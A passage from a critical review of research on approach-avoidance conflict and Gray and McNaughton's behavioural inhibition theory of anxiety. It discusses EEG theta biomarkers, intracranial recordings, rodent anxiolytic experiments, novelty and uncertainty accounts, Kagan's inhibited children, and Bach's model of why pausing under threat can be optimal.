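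Experiments on approach-avoidance conflict also have to allow for differences between people in how they balance approach against avoidance. Zorowitz, Rockhill and colleagues (2019), in *The Neural Basis of Approach-Avoidance Conflict*, suggest that earlier imaging experiments disagreed so much about which brain areas respond to conflict partly because they neglected these differences. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much conflict each of 28 participants experienced on each trial.

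### A rhythm that should peak in the middle

McNaughton and his colleagues have looked for conflict mainly with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Phoebe Neo's 2008 experiment was the first of this kind, and Corr and McNaughton describe it in detail. Participants chose between two keys. The right key had no effect on their money. The left key gave them an even chance of gaining 10 cents or losing 0, 10 or 20 cents, depending on the condition, so pressing it was worth 5, 0 or −5 cents on average. The possible gain was constant and the possible loss rose steadily, so only conflict should have peaked in the middle condition.

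Neo subtracted the average theta power in the two outer conditions from theta power in the middle one. The difference was greatest over the right frontal and left posterior scalp. Corr and McNaughton argue that risk cannot explain this difference, because all three conditions had the same probabilities. The gap between the better and worse outcomes does not explain it either, because that gap rose steadily, from 10 to 30 cents.

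The subtraction has a weakness, which some invented numbers show:

| Illustrative brain response | No loss | 10-cent loss | 20-cent loss | Middle minus average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily with loss | 2 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Rises with loss, then levels off | 2 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Peaks with conflict | 2 | 7 | 2 | 5 |

In the second row, the brain responds only to the size of the loss, but the subtraction still gives a positive result. This could easily happen, since the players in the predator game hardly distinguished between medium and high threat late in a round. Ruling it out requires theta to be stronger in the middle condition than in each of the others. *Right frontal anxiolytic-sensitive EEG 'theta' rhythm in the stop-signal task* quotes a 2011 report by Neo and McNaughton in which theta did peak in the middle condition, at a right frontal electrode called F8. Even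 a true peak could also reflect the difficulty of the choice, which was hardest in the middle condition because the two keys had the same average value there.

The location of the effect has also changed. In Corr and McNaughton's account, the largest effect in the first experiment was over the left temporal lobe, and it was stronger in people who avoided the left key more. Later experiments concentrate on F8, a site over the right frontal cortex, because that region helps people stop an action. Researchers have therefore not pursued the stronger left temporal result.

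### Stop signals, drugs and patients

The later experiments use the stop-signal task, in which people press a button when they see an arrow but hold back if they then hear a tone. The experimenters adjust the delay before the tone so that people manage to stop on about 25, 50 or 75 percent of trials. A block has 99 trials without a tone and 33 with one, 11 at each level of difficulty. For each level, the experimenters subtract the power on trials without a tone from the power on trials with one. They then subtract the average result for the 25 and 75 percent levels from the result for the 50 percent level. McNaughton and his colleagues call the difference *goal-conflict-specific rhythmicity*. They look for it between 4 and 12 cycles a second, the range of theta in rats, although researchers who study people usually set theta's upper limit at about 8.

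The drug results are the strongest reason for linking this rhythm to anxiety. In *An improved human anxiety process biomarker* (2015), Shadli, Glue, McIntosh and McNaughton found that three chemically different classes of anxiolytic reduced it. As a group, these classes do not treat panic, obsession or depression, and they share no side effects, so sleepiness is unlikely to explain the reduction. However, the 2021 paper's reanalysis of these data included only eight people who took a placebo, and the 26 who took a drug were divided among buspirone, triazolam and pregabalin. The reanalysis is better evidence for an average effect across the drugs than for a separate effect of each.

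The same paper compared three groups of 17 students with different levels of trait anxiety. The rhythm was strongest in the high-anxiety group, weaker in the middle group and absent in the low-anxiety group. The difference did not appear in the first of the three blocks, so the experimenters left that block out of later analyses. They decided this after seeing the students' results, which makes those results less convincing. But they then applied the same rule to a separate sample of 33 patients with anxiety disorders and 47 controls. The patients had a stronger rhythm than the controls, with the largest difference at 5 to 7 cycles a second.

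The experimenters had already removed seven patients with low anxiety scores and six controls with high ones, which made the groups more distinct than they would be in a clinic. The rhythm also varied widely among patients. Its average level was highest in people with social anxiety, but only half of that group were in the top quarter of all participants, and the rhythm did not differ reliably between diagnoses. McNaughton and his colleagues expected this, because they think current diagnoses group together people with different underlying problems. They may be right, but this view makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since neither a high nor a low result in a given patient would count against it.

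Shadli, Donegan and colleagues (2024), in *Is lack of goal-conflict-specific rhythmicity a biomarker for treatment resistance*, compared 20 patients who had not responded to treatment with 24 who had. They suggest that lacking the goal-conflict-specific rhythm may mark treatment resistance in generalized anxiety, but not in social anxiety or major depression. The groups are small when divided by diagnosis, so this hypothesis needs testing in a larger study.

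Researchers in other laboratories have only partly confirmed the original results. Lockhart and colleagues used the same task but found the increase in theta power at the midline, not on the right. They also found greater coherence between electrodes, meaning that the rhythms at different places were more closely synchronized. The anterior cingulate cortex, the probable source of midline theta, also responds to conflicts between responses, so their experiment is stronger evidence that conflict has an effect in this task than that a separate system handles conflict between goals.

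*Midfrontal conflict theta and parietal P300 are linked to a latent factor* (2024) also used a midline electrode, Fz, after a preliminary analysis that included some of the same participants. Conflict theta was more closely linked to externalizing problems, which include impulsive and antisocial behavior, at Fz than at F8. McNaughton's laboratory had previously found that anxiolytics affect the rhythm at Fz, so the midline results don't contradict the drug results, but they make it less clear which part of the scalp signal belongs to the BIS.

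The rhythm also varies too much within a session to be useful for repeated testing, and doing a simple relaxation task first almost eliminates it. This may be because the go/stop task offers no explicit rewards or punishments, so the goals behind going and stopping may be too weak to activate the BIS. If the rhythm does come from the BIS, people must care more about succeeding at the task than its design suggests.

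### From the scalp to the hippocampus

Scalp electrodes cannot record hippocampal theta directly, as Levita, Bois and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Behavioural Inhibition System, anxiety and hippocampal volume in a non-clinical population*, and McNaughton and his colleagues agree. The argument linking scalp recordings to the hippocampus relies on two findings. Frontal and hippocampal theta synchronize in rats, and anxiolytics change both hippocampal theta in rats and frontal activity during conflict in people. *Neuropsychological Theory as a Basis for Clinical Translation of Animal Models* concludes from evidence of this kind that the frontal signal should be functionally equivalent to hippocampal theta in rats.

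However, anxiolytics slow hippocampal theta in rats, whereas they weaken the frontal rhythm in people. The same drug could have both effects, but they are less alike than the shared name "theta" suggests.

Shadli and colleagues located the sources of the scalp rhythm in the frontal cortex. These sources could be responding to signals from the hippocampus, or the frontal cortex could be detecting the conflict by itself. In 2021, McNaughton's group was using fMRI to find out which. Until someone records from both regions during the same conflict, the rhythm is evidence about the frontal cortex, and any claim about the hippocampus depends on the analogy with rats.

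Levita and colleagues found that, among 30 healthy students, those who scored higher on sensitivity to punishment had a larger right hippocampus, after adjusting for age, sex and head size. The scores explained 11 percent of the variation in volume beyond what those three factors explained. The association was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the size of the hippocampus does not show what it responds to.

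### Recordings from inside the brain

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start, and researchers can use these electrodes to record directly from the hippocampus. In one such recording, which the 2021 paper cites, patients did a virtual-reality version of a rodent test, and their hippocampal theta peaked at about 8 cycles a second. This is close to the frequency of the scalp rhythm in anxious students, though two brain areas can have rhythms of the same frequency without influencing each other.

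In *Cortical-limbic circuit dynamics of approach-avoidance conflict in humans*, Staveland, Oberschulte and colleagues (2026) used such electrodes to study conflict as it developed. Twenty patients played a game based on Pac-Man. The player moved along a corridor to collect up to five dots, while a ghost paced back and forth at the far end. Getting closer to the ghost made an attack more likely. Players caught by the ghost lost a life and all the points from that trial. They could turn back at any time and leave where they had started. A fifth of the 240 trials had no ghost.

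The researchers first tested the game on 191 people online. On average, these players collected 3.8 of the five dots before turning back, and they went closer to the ghost when the last dot was large. Most said they felt anxiety, stress and suspense. The patients played similarly.

The researchers recorded from 631 sites in the hippocampus, the amygdala, the orbitofrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex and the middle frontal gyrus, which lies on the outer side of the frontal lobe. They compared theta power, between 3 and 8 cycles a second, in the last 1.5 seconds before the player turned back and the first 1.5 seconds afterward. The table shows how much higher it was before the turn, in standard deviations of power during the pauses between trials:

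| Area | Ghost present | No ghost |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Amygdala | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Middle frontal gyrus | 0.06 | −0.06 |

The difference was statistically reliable in every area except the middle frontal gyrus when the ghost was present, and in no area when it was absent. Staveland and colleagues infer that movement and reward alone are unlikely to explain the effect. The inference is reasonable for the hippocampus, where the difference was three times as large with the ghost, but weaker for the amygdala, where the two values are close. There were also four times as many trials with the ghost as without it, which made a real effect easier to detect in the ghost trials. The researchers analyzed the two kinds of trial separately, but a direct test of whether the ghost changed the effect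 would be more convincing.

Theta rhythms in different areas also became more synchronized as the player approached the ghost, and less synchronized after the player turned back. The link between the amygdala and the hippocampus was about 1.5 times as strong as the amygdala's link to the middle frontal gyrus. Gray and McNaughton's theory includes a network of this kind, in which theta coordinates the parts.

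The direction of influence fits the theory less well. Theta in the amygdala and middle frontal gyrus tended to lead theta in the orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate cortex. The hippocampus did not consistently lead or follow any other area. One might expect it to lead if it were the main source of a signal that biases the others. But in the theory the hippocampus also receives copies of goals from the areas it influences, and signals travelling both ways could hide a lead in either direction.

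Players approached for longer before turning back on trials where theta was better synchronized across the network. Gray and McNaughton would expect the opposite if theta carried a bias toward avoidance. In mice, strengthening theta synchrony between the ventral hippocampus and the medial prefrontal cortex did increase avoidance. The players' fast activity, between 70 and 150 cycles a second, fits the theory better. Researchers use this activity as an approximate measure of how much nearby cells are firing. Players turned back earlier when it was more similar in the hippocampus and the middle frontal gyrus.

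Ghost attacks tested the difference between anxiety and fear. Danger was greatest during an attack, but theta power fell about a second after the attack began, once the player had turned to escape. Fast activity increased instead at some sites in the middle frontal gyrus, mostly on the right. It fell again during attacks that the player could escape, and stayed higher when the ghost sped up and capture was certain. Theta power therefore does not simply rise and fall with danger. Gray and McNaughton would expect this, because a player who is running away has only one strong goal.

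Staveland and colleagues are more cautious. They think theta could reflect conflict, uncertainty about what the ghost will do, or the effort of controlling one's behavior. They lean toward the last two because synchrony fell as soon as players turned back, even when there were still dots to collect and some conflict should have remained. This argument is weaker if conflict requires the two goals to be nearly equal, as it does in Gray and McNaughton's definition. A player who has decided to leave may still want the dots, but escape is now the stronger goal. Conflict, uncertainty and control would all decline at that moment, so the fall in synchrony can't be used to determine which of them theta reflects.

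The patients' doctors placed the electrodes where they needed them, and there were too few to compare the anterior and posterior hippocampus. This comparison matters because the theory's best evidence from animals concerns the ventral hippocampus, which corresponds to the anterior part in people. The game varied the size of the dots, but the main analyses compared approach with retreat instead of strong conflict with weak conflict. During the approach, the player's points, the danger and the conflict increased together. The recordings show that the human hippocampus takes part in a theta network while people decide whether to go on or turn back, but they don't show that this network is a separate system for conflict. A stronger test would vary the reward while keeping the danger constant, and compare patients on an anxiolytic with patients on a placebo.

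## Novelty, uncertainty and conflict told apart

A hungry rat that finds food in a strange arena waits before eating, although it would eat the same food at once in its own cage. In Gray's 1982 theory, strangeness alone can stop the rat, because extreme novelty is a direct input to the behavioral inhibition system (BIS). In the revised theory, the rat stops because its desire to eat conflicts with its desire to avoid danger, and the strangeness matters only because it makes the place seem dangerous. Both versions predict that the rat will wait and that an anxiolytic will shorten the wait. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs to present either novelty or conflict without the other.

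### Which kinds of novelty count

The older list of inputs to the behavioral inhibition system included novelty because a new thing may bring punishment, as Morgan explains in *Behavioral Inhibition* (2006). By 2000, Gray and McNaughton treated only "novel stimuli of certain kinds" as potential threats, and held that the animal must also have a reason to approach.

Novelty can supply both sides of the conflict by itself. According to *The behavioural profile of anxiolytic drugs*, animals explore things that are mildly new and avoid things that are too new, much as a harmless sound becomes unpleasant if it is loud enough. Repeated exposure moves the balance from avoidance toward approach, until the thing is no longer new and the animal ignores it. Some invented numbers show what this implies:

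| Exposure | Novelty | Approach | Avoidance | Expected behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 6 | 14 | Retreat |
| Second | 7 | 8 | 8 | Stopping and risk assessment |
| Third | 4 | 7 | 2 | Exploration |
| Tenth | 0 | 0 | 0 | No interest |

Novelty falls steadily in this example, but conflict peaks at the second exposure. The animal should stop and look around most at the first exposure if novelty stops behavior directly, but most at the second if conflict is necessary. In practice, the starting point depends on the animal's earlier experience, which the experimenter seldom knows.

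Many researchers assume that an unfamiliar place creates a conflict. *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety*, for example, describes a rodent in a new maze as choosing between exploring for food or company and retreating from possible predators. This is plausible, but researchers usually measure how much the animal explores, which doesn't show how strong either tendency is.

### What anxiolytics change in a new place

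In the open-field test, experimenters move a rat from its home cage to a large, brightly lit arena, sometimes with loud noise. More fearful rats defecate more. Anxiolytics do not reduce this defecation, and drugs that act on 5-HT1A receptors can cause it in conditions where undrugged rats do not defecate. Anxiolytics also do not change the startle response to novel stimuli. Drugged rats therefore still react to novelty, just as they still flinch at a shock.

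Rats in a new place eat and drink less and have less contact with other rats, and the older anxiolytics reduce all these effects. A single dose of the newer anxiolytics does not restore eating in a new place, but repeated doses do. Bright light and noise can strengthen this suppression, which suggests that threat matters as well as unfamiliarity.

Eating is an awkward measure, however, because benzodiazepines make rats eat larger meals in general. Experimenters need to compare eating in a new place with eating in a familiar one, as Yeates and colleagues did when they silenced a hippocampal pathway. Their rats started eating sooner only in the new place, which fits both versions of the theory.

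Anxiolytics also reduce approach to new things, which is harder to explain. In experiments from the 1970s, Hughes put rats in one half of a box, took them out, and injected them with chlordiazepoxide or a placebo. He then put them back with both halves open. The drugged rats entered the new half less often than the placebo rats, even though they moved about more overall, so sleepiness does not explain the difference.

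In 1966, Ison and colleagues tested rats in a T-shaped maze. Each rat spent three minutes in the stem, where it could see a black arm and a white arm through glass partitions. The experimenters then removed the rat and changed one arm to match the color of the other, so only a rat that remembered the earlier colors could tell which arm had changed. Undrugged rats entered the changed arm about 75 percent of the time. Rats given the barbiturate sodium amylobarbitone chose at random.

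If anxiolytics only made things less aversive, they should have had the opposite effect. Suppose a changed arm attracts a rat with a strength of 6 and repels it with a strength of 4. If a drug cuts the repulsion to 1, the net attraction rises from 2 to 5, so the rat should enter the arm more often. A general loss of interest in attractive things doesn't explain the result either, because the drugs don't reduce running or lever pressing for food.

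### Two explanations for the loss of curiosity

Gray and McNaughton first suggest that the drugs make animals worse at detecting novelty. This could explain most of the results so far without appealing to conflict. A rat that does not notice a place is strange has no reason to delay eating there, and one that does not notice a maze arm has changed has no reason to prefer it.

A 1967 experiment by McGonigle and colleagues supports this idea. Rats first learned to choose black over white, or the reverse, and received food for half of their correct choices. The experimenters then added horizontal and vertical stripes that gave the same information as the colors. During this stage, half of the rats received sodium amylobarbitone and the other half a placebo. In a final test without the drug or the colors, the placebo group chose the correct stripes 80 percent of the time, while the drug group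 showed no sign of having learned about them. However, the intermittent food could have contributed to this difference along with novelty.

Other evidence suggests that rats given anxiolytics can detect novelty. When undrugged rats explore a T-maze twice, 70 to 80 percent of them choose a different arm the second time, partly because they tend to vary the place they visit and partly because they tend to vary the direction they turn. McNaughton and Feldon found in 1980 that anxiolytics seemed to affect only the tendency to vary direction. A rat that still seeks out the less familiar arm must be able to tell which arm that is. Chlordiazepoxide abolishes alternation at a dose of 20 milligrams per kilogram but not at 5, although the lower dose is enough to change behavior in many conflict tasks. Poor detection of novelty also would not explain why the drugs release punished behavior in animals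 that already know the task well.

Gray and McNaughton's second explanation is that entering a changed place is a form of risk assessment. The rat goes in to find out whether the change is dangerous, and an anxiolytic reduces its need to find out. The drugs also reduce other kinds of cautious approach, such as stretching the body toward a possible danger. They make rats less likely to bury an electrified probe, which a rat does by going near it and spraying bedding at it. Rats sometimes bury new objects in the same way, even when they have not been shocked.

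This second explanation fits the revised theory better, but it risks becoming circular. A theorist can classify an approach as risk assessment if an anxiolytic reduces it, and as reward seeking if the drug has no effect. The rats' movements could provide independent evidence. A rat that is assessing risk should hesitate and stretch toward the changed arm, whereas a rat that finds the change purely attractive should run in as it would for food.

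### Why rearing both rises and falls

Rats often stand on their hind legs to look around, and Gray and McNaughton regard this rearing as part of risk assessment. Anxiolytics usually reduce it but sometimes increase it. Robert and Caroline Blanchard explained this with their finding that rats rear most when a possible threat is moderate, and less when it is greater or smaller.

If an anxiolytic makes a situation seem less threatening, its effect on rearing depends on how threatened the rat was beforehand. A very threatened rat moves toward the top of the curve and rears more, while a moderately threatened one moves down the other side and rears less. McNaughton found that an anxiolytic increased rearing in a stressful open field and reduced it in a milder one. In a 1974 experiment by Fukuda and Iwahara, anxiolytics increased rearing in the first few minutes and reduced it later, when the rats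 had presumably become less anxious.

A curve that rises and falls can fit almost any result unless the experimenter knows the level of threat beforehand. The difference between McNaughton's two arenas is good evidence in this respect, because the experimenters controlled how stressful each one was. Time in the arena is a weaker guide, because threat and novelty decline together.

Findings on rearing also support a link between exploration and conflict resolution. Buspirone steadily reduces both rearing and water-maze learning as the dose rises, a pattern not seen in many other tasks. Gray and McNaughton speculate that both effects reflect a loss of the ability to gather information. McNaughton has informally observed that undrugged rats spend a lot of time rearing once they reach the hidden platform, perhaps to learn where they are.

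### Conflict between known outcomes

The distinct behavior the Blanchards saw in rats when a cat might be present could be a response to uncertainty rather than conflict. Frederico Graeff adopted this view in a 1994 scheme that ordered defensive behavior by how close the danger is. He put uncertain danger at the far end, beyond danger that is distant but certain, and assigned anxiety and risk assessment to uncertain danger.

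McNaughton objects that Miller's rats were in conflict without being uncertain, because they knew about both the food and the shock. He also points out that anxiolytics affect anxious behavior at every defensive distance, which would be surprising if anxiety were a response only to the most remote dangers.

Miller's rats are an imperfect example because even an experienced rat cannot be sure that the next run will end like the last. Other experiments made the outcomes clearer. In a 1994 experiment, Hascoët and colleagues let animals choose between a response that always brought both food and punishment and one that was never punished but had to be made eight times to bring food. Diazepam and several drugs that act on 5-HT1A receptors made the animals choose the punished option more often. The animals could learn exactly what each option would bring, so the drugs probably did not work by reducing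 uncertainty.

Long training does not remove the effect either. In one procedure, animals work for food, but work less during an occasional signal that warns of an unavoidable shock. McNaughton found in 1985 that chlordiazepoxide weakened this suppression even after lengthy training, when neither the signal nor the shock could have been new. This is a less pure conflict than punishment, because working does not cause the shock, but the result still shows that familiarity alone does not make behavior insensitive to the drug.

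Schedules of food reward provide a test of uncertainty without an obvious threat. On a fixed-interval schedule, food becomes available at a set time after the last reward, typically one minute. On a variable-interval schedule, the time changes unpredictably. Anxiolytics increase responding on the fixed schedule but have no consistent effect on the variable one, whereas they should affect the variable schedule more if they worked by relieving uncertainty. Gray and McNaughton argue that an animal on the fixed schedule has to hold back when it knows that responding is useless, but on the variable schedule it never has a reliable reason to hold back. However, uncertainty about danger might have a different effect from uncertainty about food.

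### Accounts that start from uncertainty

Many theorists nevertheless think that uncertainty is basic to anxiety. *Counteracting uncertainty* lists several accounts that link anxiety to estimates of uncertainty and to a perceived inability to predict when threats will be absent. One is the entropy model of uncertainty, which Jacob Hirsh, Raymond Mar and Jordan Peterson proposed in 2012.

Entropy is a measure of how evenly probability is spread over a set of possibilities. If each possibility has probability *p*, then

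entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

and the result is in bits. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of one bit, and four have an entropy of two bits. In the entropy model, living things have to keep their uncertainty at a manageable level, and they experience it as anxiety. The model links this anxiety to activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and the release of noradrenaline.

The entropy model is closer to Gray and McNaughton's theory than its name suggests, because in it uncertainty arises from conflict between competing ways of seeing a situation or acting in it. Miller's rat knows what is at the end of the alley, so it is not very uncertain about outcomes. But at the point where approach and avoidance are equal, it is as uncertain as it can be about which of the two actions to take. McNaughton's objection therefore applies to theories about uncertain outcomes but not to the entropy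 model.

The two theories differ in how much the stakes matter. The next table uses invented strengths and turns them into probabilities by dividing each strength by the total:

| Illustrative case | Strengths of the goals | Entropy (bits) | Goal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trivial goals | 1, 1 | 1.0 | No |
| Two strong, balanced goals | 8, 8 | 1.0 | Yes |
| One dominant goal | 14, 2 | 0.54 | No |
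| Four trivial goals | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.0 | No |

Entropy calculated this way is the same for two trivial goals as for two strong ones, and higher for four goals that hardly matter. By this measure, someone choosing among four similar brands of soap would be more anxious than someone deciding whether to have a risky operation. The model could give more weight to important goals, but it would then be hard to distinguish from Gray and McNaughton's definition.

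Part of the disagreement is about what "uncertainty" means. *Understanding anxiety through uncertainty quantification* criticizes psychologists for defining and measuring it in divergent ways. Because research in economics has found that people have separate aversions to risk, uncertainty and ambiguity, Corr and McNaughton conclude that an experiment on conflict should balance all three across its conditions. McNaughton accepts that uncertainty often helps to produce anxiety, but in 2011 he still listed its exact role as an open question. One simple possibility is that uncertainty about a danger's size or location makes it harder for either approach or avoidance to dominate, so the conflict lasts longer.

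### Mismatch signals in the hippocampus

The hippocampus also responds when events differ from what a person expects, even if the person has nothing to gain or lose. Dharshan Kumaran and Eleanor Maguire showed this in a 2006 brain-imaging experiment in which people watched short sequences of pictures. The hippocampus was most active when a sequence began in a familiar order and then departed from it. A completely new order did not have the same effect, so the hippocampus was responding to a broken expectation rather than to novelty in general.

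We would expect this result from Gray's 1982 theory, in which the comparator checked events against predictions. It is harder to derive from the revised theory, in which the comparator's inputs are goals. The hippocampus responded even though the pictures did not give people two strong goals.

Gray and McNaughton could answer that a mismatch may activate the hippocampus without stopping behavior, since *Behavioural effects of large septo-hippocampal lesions* refers to evidence that the hippocampus often processes a good deal of information without producing any output. This is consistent with the experiment, in which the people who saw the altered sequences had no reason to become anxious. But it also means that hippocampal activity is not by itself a sign of conflict, which weakens any argument for the theory that relies on imaging alone. To support the revised theory, an experimenter has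 to show that a conflict changes behavior in a way that a mismatch does not.

### Kagan's inhibited children

The term "behavioral inhibition" has a second meaning in developmental psychology. In the 1980s, Jerome Kagan and his colleagues began to use it for a temperament in some young children. When inhibited children meet unfamiliar people, objects or situations, they stop playing, become watchful and tend to retreat toward their mothers. Morgan reports estimates that 10 to 20 percent of children have this temperament, though these come from only a few studies. Morgan also reports that the temperament is moderately stable up to age seven and a half.

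To measure the temperament in a laboratory, researchers may have a stranger enter the room where a child is playing near its mother, or ask the child to dip a finger into small cups of water or of red or black liquid. The child's "fear score" reflects how far it fails to engage with the people and things it meets. Kagan therefore defined inhibition by its trigger, unfamiliarity rather than conflict. He attributed differences between children to how strongly the amygdala, rather than the septo-hippocampal system, reacts to novelty. Morgan concludes that the two ideas are conceptually related but that researchers measure them very differently.

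Two children could get the same fear score for different reasons. One may have no interest in the stranger and want only to get away, which Gray and McNaughton call fear, while the other may want to join in but hold back, which they call anxiety. Barker, Buzzell and Fox (2019) argue in *Approach, avoidance, and the detection of conflict* that inhibited children are mostly like the second child. In their view, these children are unusually sensitive to both reward and threat, so unfamiliar or unpredictable situations trigger the urges to approach and to avoid at the same time. This conflict raises arousal and leads to "onlooking", in which a child watches others without joining them.

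This proposal would reconcile Kagan's work with the revised theory, because novelty would inhibit these children by creating a conflict. Unlike a pure fear account, it also predicts that inhibited children will approach attractive things more eagerly than other children when nothing unfamiliar is present. *Shyness in Early Infancy* notes that most researchers have equated infant shyness with fear of strangers and have seldom considered that a shy infant might also want contact. It adds that inhibition increases markedly between 6 and 12 months of age while approach stays fairly stable, which suggests that they are separate tendencies and not two ends of one scale.

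Later anxiety provides indirect evidence of conflict. According to *Disentangling the role of different resting-state neural markers of adolescent behavioral inhibition*, inhibited children are nearly four times as likely as uninhibited ones to develop social anxiety disorder, although only about 40 percent of them do. Morgan describes a study by Schwartz and colleagues that followed children from about the age of two into adolescence. Early inhibition predicted general social anxiety but not specific fears. This fits a conflict, since most people want company even if they dread it, but few people who fear snakes want to be near one. The fit is imperfect, because early inhibition also did not predict anxiety about performing. People who have to perform in public usually have a reason to do it, so they should face a conflict too.

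A child's self-control complicates the measurement. From about the age of two, children get better at overriding strong impulses, so a child who approaches a stranger may feel as much conflict as one who does not. Researchers would have to measure approach, avoidance and self-control separately to tell which produced a given score.

### Crossing novelty with conflict

The clearest way to separate novelty from conflict is to vary them independently, so that animals or people meet familiar and unfamiliar things both with and without a conflict. Drug experiments provide some evidence on each of the four combinations, although they used different tasks:

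| Situation | No goal conflict | Goal conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Running to food that is always there: anxiolytics make no consistent difference | Choosing between punished and unpunished food: anxiolytics increase punished choices |
| Unfamiliar | Entering a changed maze arm: a barbiturate removes the preference, but nobody measured the conflict | Eating in a strange place: older anxiolytics reduce the delay |

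The evidence from familiar situations supports the revised theory. The drugs have an effect when there is conflict and little or none otherwise, so novelty is not necessary. Evidence from people also supports the theory. Hippocampal damage changed choices only when familiar good and bad images appeared together, and theta in Neo's experiment peaked where known gains and losses balanced.

Unfamiliar situations are harder to interpret because conflict and novelty usually come together. In the water maze, for example, diazepam normally impairs learning, but not if the rats have already become used to swimming in the pool. That practice makes the pool familiar, but it also removes a source of conflict, the rats' habit of staying close to the wall, which competes with searching for the platform. Either change could explain the loss of the drug effect.

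The decisive case is novelty without conflict. If novelty activates the BIS directly, it should stop behavior in this case, and an anxiolytic should reduce the stopping. If only conflict activates the BIS, the animal may look at the new thing or move away from it, but an anxiolytic should make no difference. Ison and colleagues' changed arm might be such a case, and the barbiturate did have an effect, but it reduced approach instead of releasing suppressed behavior. Without a separate measure of avoidance, it is also unclear whether the rats were in conflict.

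The method in Chen, Reutter and colleagues' *Overcoming Automatic Behavioral Tendencies in Approach‐Avoidance Conflict Decisions* (2025) could help to create this case in people. They taught 75 participants that one cue signaled something pleasant, another something unpleasant, a third both and a fourth neither. Participants then used a joystick either to approach a cue and receive what it signaled or to avoid it and receive nothing. With the single-outcome cues, people were faster to approach the pleasant one and avoid the unpleasant one than to do the opposite when instructed to. All four cues were familiar by then, but only the third combined a pleasant outcome with an unpleasant one.

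An experimenter could add novelty by showing each of these cues against either a familiar or a new background, while keeping the outcomes the same. Participants would first rate the new backgrounds, and the experimenter would discard any they found threatening or especially attractive. If novelty has a direct effect, people should approach even the purely pleasant cue more slowly against a new background, and an anxiolytic should remove that delay. If novelty matters only through conflict, the drug should speed up approach to the cue with both outcomes against either background, and leave approach to the pleasant cue unchanged.

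## Why stopping can be the right response

An animal that stops in front of food stays hungry, and the food may be gone by the time it moves. A brain system that stops behavior during conflict is useful only if the pause does more good than harm. Researchers have explained the pause in three ways. Gray and McNaughton, like the Blanchards, think it gives the animal time to gather information about the danger. Others think it is the time a difficult decision takes. Bach (2015), in *Anxiety-Like Behavioural Inhibition Is Normative under Environmental Threat-Reward Correlations*, proposed that waiting can reduce the expected loss from approaching, even if the animal learns nothing and has already decided what to do.

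Some evidence links holding still to better use of information. In *The neurocomputational link between defensive cardiac states and approach-avoidance arbitration under threat*, Klaassen, de Voogd and colleagues (2024) had 58 people choose whether to approach a target that could bring one to five euros or one to five electric shocks. While people waited to respond, their heart rates fell by nearly two beats a minute on average, a sign of freezing. On trials where the heart slowed more, people's choices depended more on the difference between the money and the shocks. But they also responded faster on those trials, and the slowing did not depend on the amounts at stake, so it may reflect readiness to act rather than conflict.

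The evidence on decision time is also mixed. In the hippocampal damage experiment, healthy people took almost a second longer over pairs of good and bad images, as expected if conflict makes decisions harder. In *Computational phenotyping of brain-behavior dynamics underlying approach-avoidance conflict in major depressive disorder*, Pedersen, Ironside and colleagues (2021) modeled decisions as a running total of evidence and found that the model fitted better when conflict could change how much evidence people needed to decide. But they measured conflict as the absolute difference between reward and aversiveness, which is smallest when conflict is greatest, and the effect was positive. Unless they reversed the measure before fitting the model, people needed more evidence when the choice was easier, the opposite of what Pedersen and colleagues expected.

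### When danger fades faster than the reward

Bach's explanation starts from a standard conflict test for rats. A food pellet appears at a signal and disappears if the rat is slow to take it, and taking it sometimes brings a shock. The rat has to decide whether to take the pellet and, if so, when. In the test, the chance of a shock is the same at every moment, so a rat that is going to take the pellet should do so immediately, because waiting only risks losing it.

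A rat new to the apparatus does not know this and has to rely on what it expects from other places. In nature, food and predators often occur together. A predator may become alert when food for its prey appears, then lose interest after waiting without success. A rat that expects this pattern will believe the danger is greatest when the food appears and fades afterward.

Bach assumes that the values of the food and the shock stay fixed and add together, that the rat knows how quickly food disappears, and that it moves exactly when it intends to. The rat decides whether and when to go before the food appears, and going later does not change how long it stays at the food. Let *G* be the value of the food and *C* the cost of the shock. Let *g*(*t*) be the chance that the food is still there after a wait of *t*, and *r*(*t*) the chance of a shock, as the rat believes it to be. The average value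 of going after that wait is

value(*t*) = *G* × *g*(*t*) − *C* × *r*(*t*)

Waiting a moment longer reduces the expected gain, but it also reduces the expected loss if the danger is fading. The rat should wait as long as the loss is falling faster than the gain, and go when the two are falling equally fast:

*G* × *g*′(*t*) = *C* × *r*′(*t*)

Here the prime marks a rate of change. Waiting is worthwhile only if the expected loss falls faster than the expected gain at some point, and more slowly later. If the danger is constant, waiting doesn't reduce the expected loss, so the best wait is zero, however bad the shock. If the danger fades, a larger *C* means that each moment of waiting reduces the expected loss by more without reducing the expected gain by more, so the best wait gets longer. Raising the chance of a shock by the same factor at every moment has the same effect.

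In this example, the food is worth 1 and both chances fall exponentially. The chance that the food is still there falls at a rate of 0.8 per second, and the chance of a shock starts at 0.3 and falls at a rate of 4 per second. The best wait is then ln(1.5*C*)/3.2 seconds.

| Cost of shock (*C*) | Best wait | Average value after best wait | Average value of going at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 s | 0.72 | 0.70 |
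| 2 | 0.34 s | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.56 s | 0.51 | −0.20 |

In the last row, a rat that goes at once loses on average, while a rat that waits about half a second gains.

### Four experiments with a faster game

Bach tested these predictions with a new version of the predator game. Players waited in a safe square while up to six tokens appeared one after another, each lasting 1.25 seconds on average. Depending on the predator's color, leaving the safe square for a tenth of a second carried a 10, 20 or 30 percent chance of waking it. The danger did not fade after a token appeared, so players had no objective reason to wait.

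The 20 players in the first experiment approached less often when the predator was more dangerous or when they had more tokens to lose. When they did approach, they waited longer in both cases. Another 21 players behaved the same way when Bach varied which color marked which predator.

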